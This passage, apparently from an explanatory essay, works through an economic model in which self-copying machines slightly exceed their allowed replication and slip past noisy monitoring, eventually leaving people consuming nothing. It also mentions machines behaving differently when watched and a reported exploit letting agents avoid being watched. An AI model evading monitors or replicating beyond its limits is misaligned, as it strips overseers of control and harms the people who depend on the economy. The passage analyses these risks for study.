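The most surprising result concerns the case in between, where buyers can measure how many copies a machine has made, but with some error. Suppose the error is never more than 0.1, and small errors are more common than large ones. A standard machine then always gives a reading between 0.9 and 1.1. Suppose also that firms destroy all the copies made by any machine whose reading falls outside that range. The average number of surviving copies is

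copies made × chance of a normal reading

If the likelihood of an error falls in a straight line from its peak at zero to nothing at 0.1 in either direction, this gives:

| Copies made | Chance of an abnormal reading | Surviving copies, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 1 |
| 1.01 | 0.5% | 1.005 |
| 1.02 | 2% | 0.9996 |
| 1.05 | 12.5% | 0.92 |

Firms catch a machine that copies itself much too often, so it dies out, but one that makes only 1% too many copies almost always escapes detection, and its numbers grow. Ely and Szentes prove that some machine can spread this way whenever measurement error is above zero, however small. Imperfect monitoring therefore leads to the same stable outcome as no monitoring, in which people consume nothing.

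They still own every firm and all the electricity, but this does not help them because the firms make no profit and the price of electricity has fallen to zero. Unlike the starvation in Coles and Hammond's economy, this outcome is inefficient, since everyone could be better off with fewer machines.

The proof shows where the economy could end up, but not how soon. In the example, the machines that make 1.01 copies would take about 140 generations to double. If measurements were ten times as accurate, the fastest-growing machine that could escape would take about 14,000 generations to double. Better monitoring could therefore give people much more time, even though it could never make the good equilibrium perfectly stable.

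The result also depends on how errors are distributed. Ely and Szentes assume that errors become steadily rarer as they approach the limit, so a machine that makes slightly too many copies is very unlikely to give an abnormal reading. If all errors up to 0.1 were equally likely, a machine that made 1.01 copies would have a 5% chance of an abnormal reading. By destroying the copies they caught, firms could reduce the average number of surviving copies to 0.96 and stop the machine from spreading.

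Buyers in the model also judge a machine by a single reading from the machine that made it. Real firms could keep records, and the average of a thousand readings from machines with the same software would usually be accurate enough to tell 1.01 copies from one. This would work only if firms knew which machines ran the same software, and if the machines did not behave differently when watched. The exploit that METR and Redwood found at OpenAI shows that agents may sometimes be able to avoid being watched at all.

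A more basic limitation is that nobody in the model can change a machine's software. In reality, developers can retrain an AI or go back to an earlier version. People would also notice shops emptying long before consumption reached zero, and a government could then limit the number of machines or ration their electricity. The model has no government, and no single firm in it is large enough to solve the problem by unplugging its own machines.
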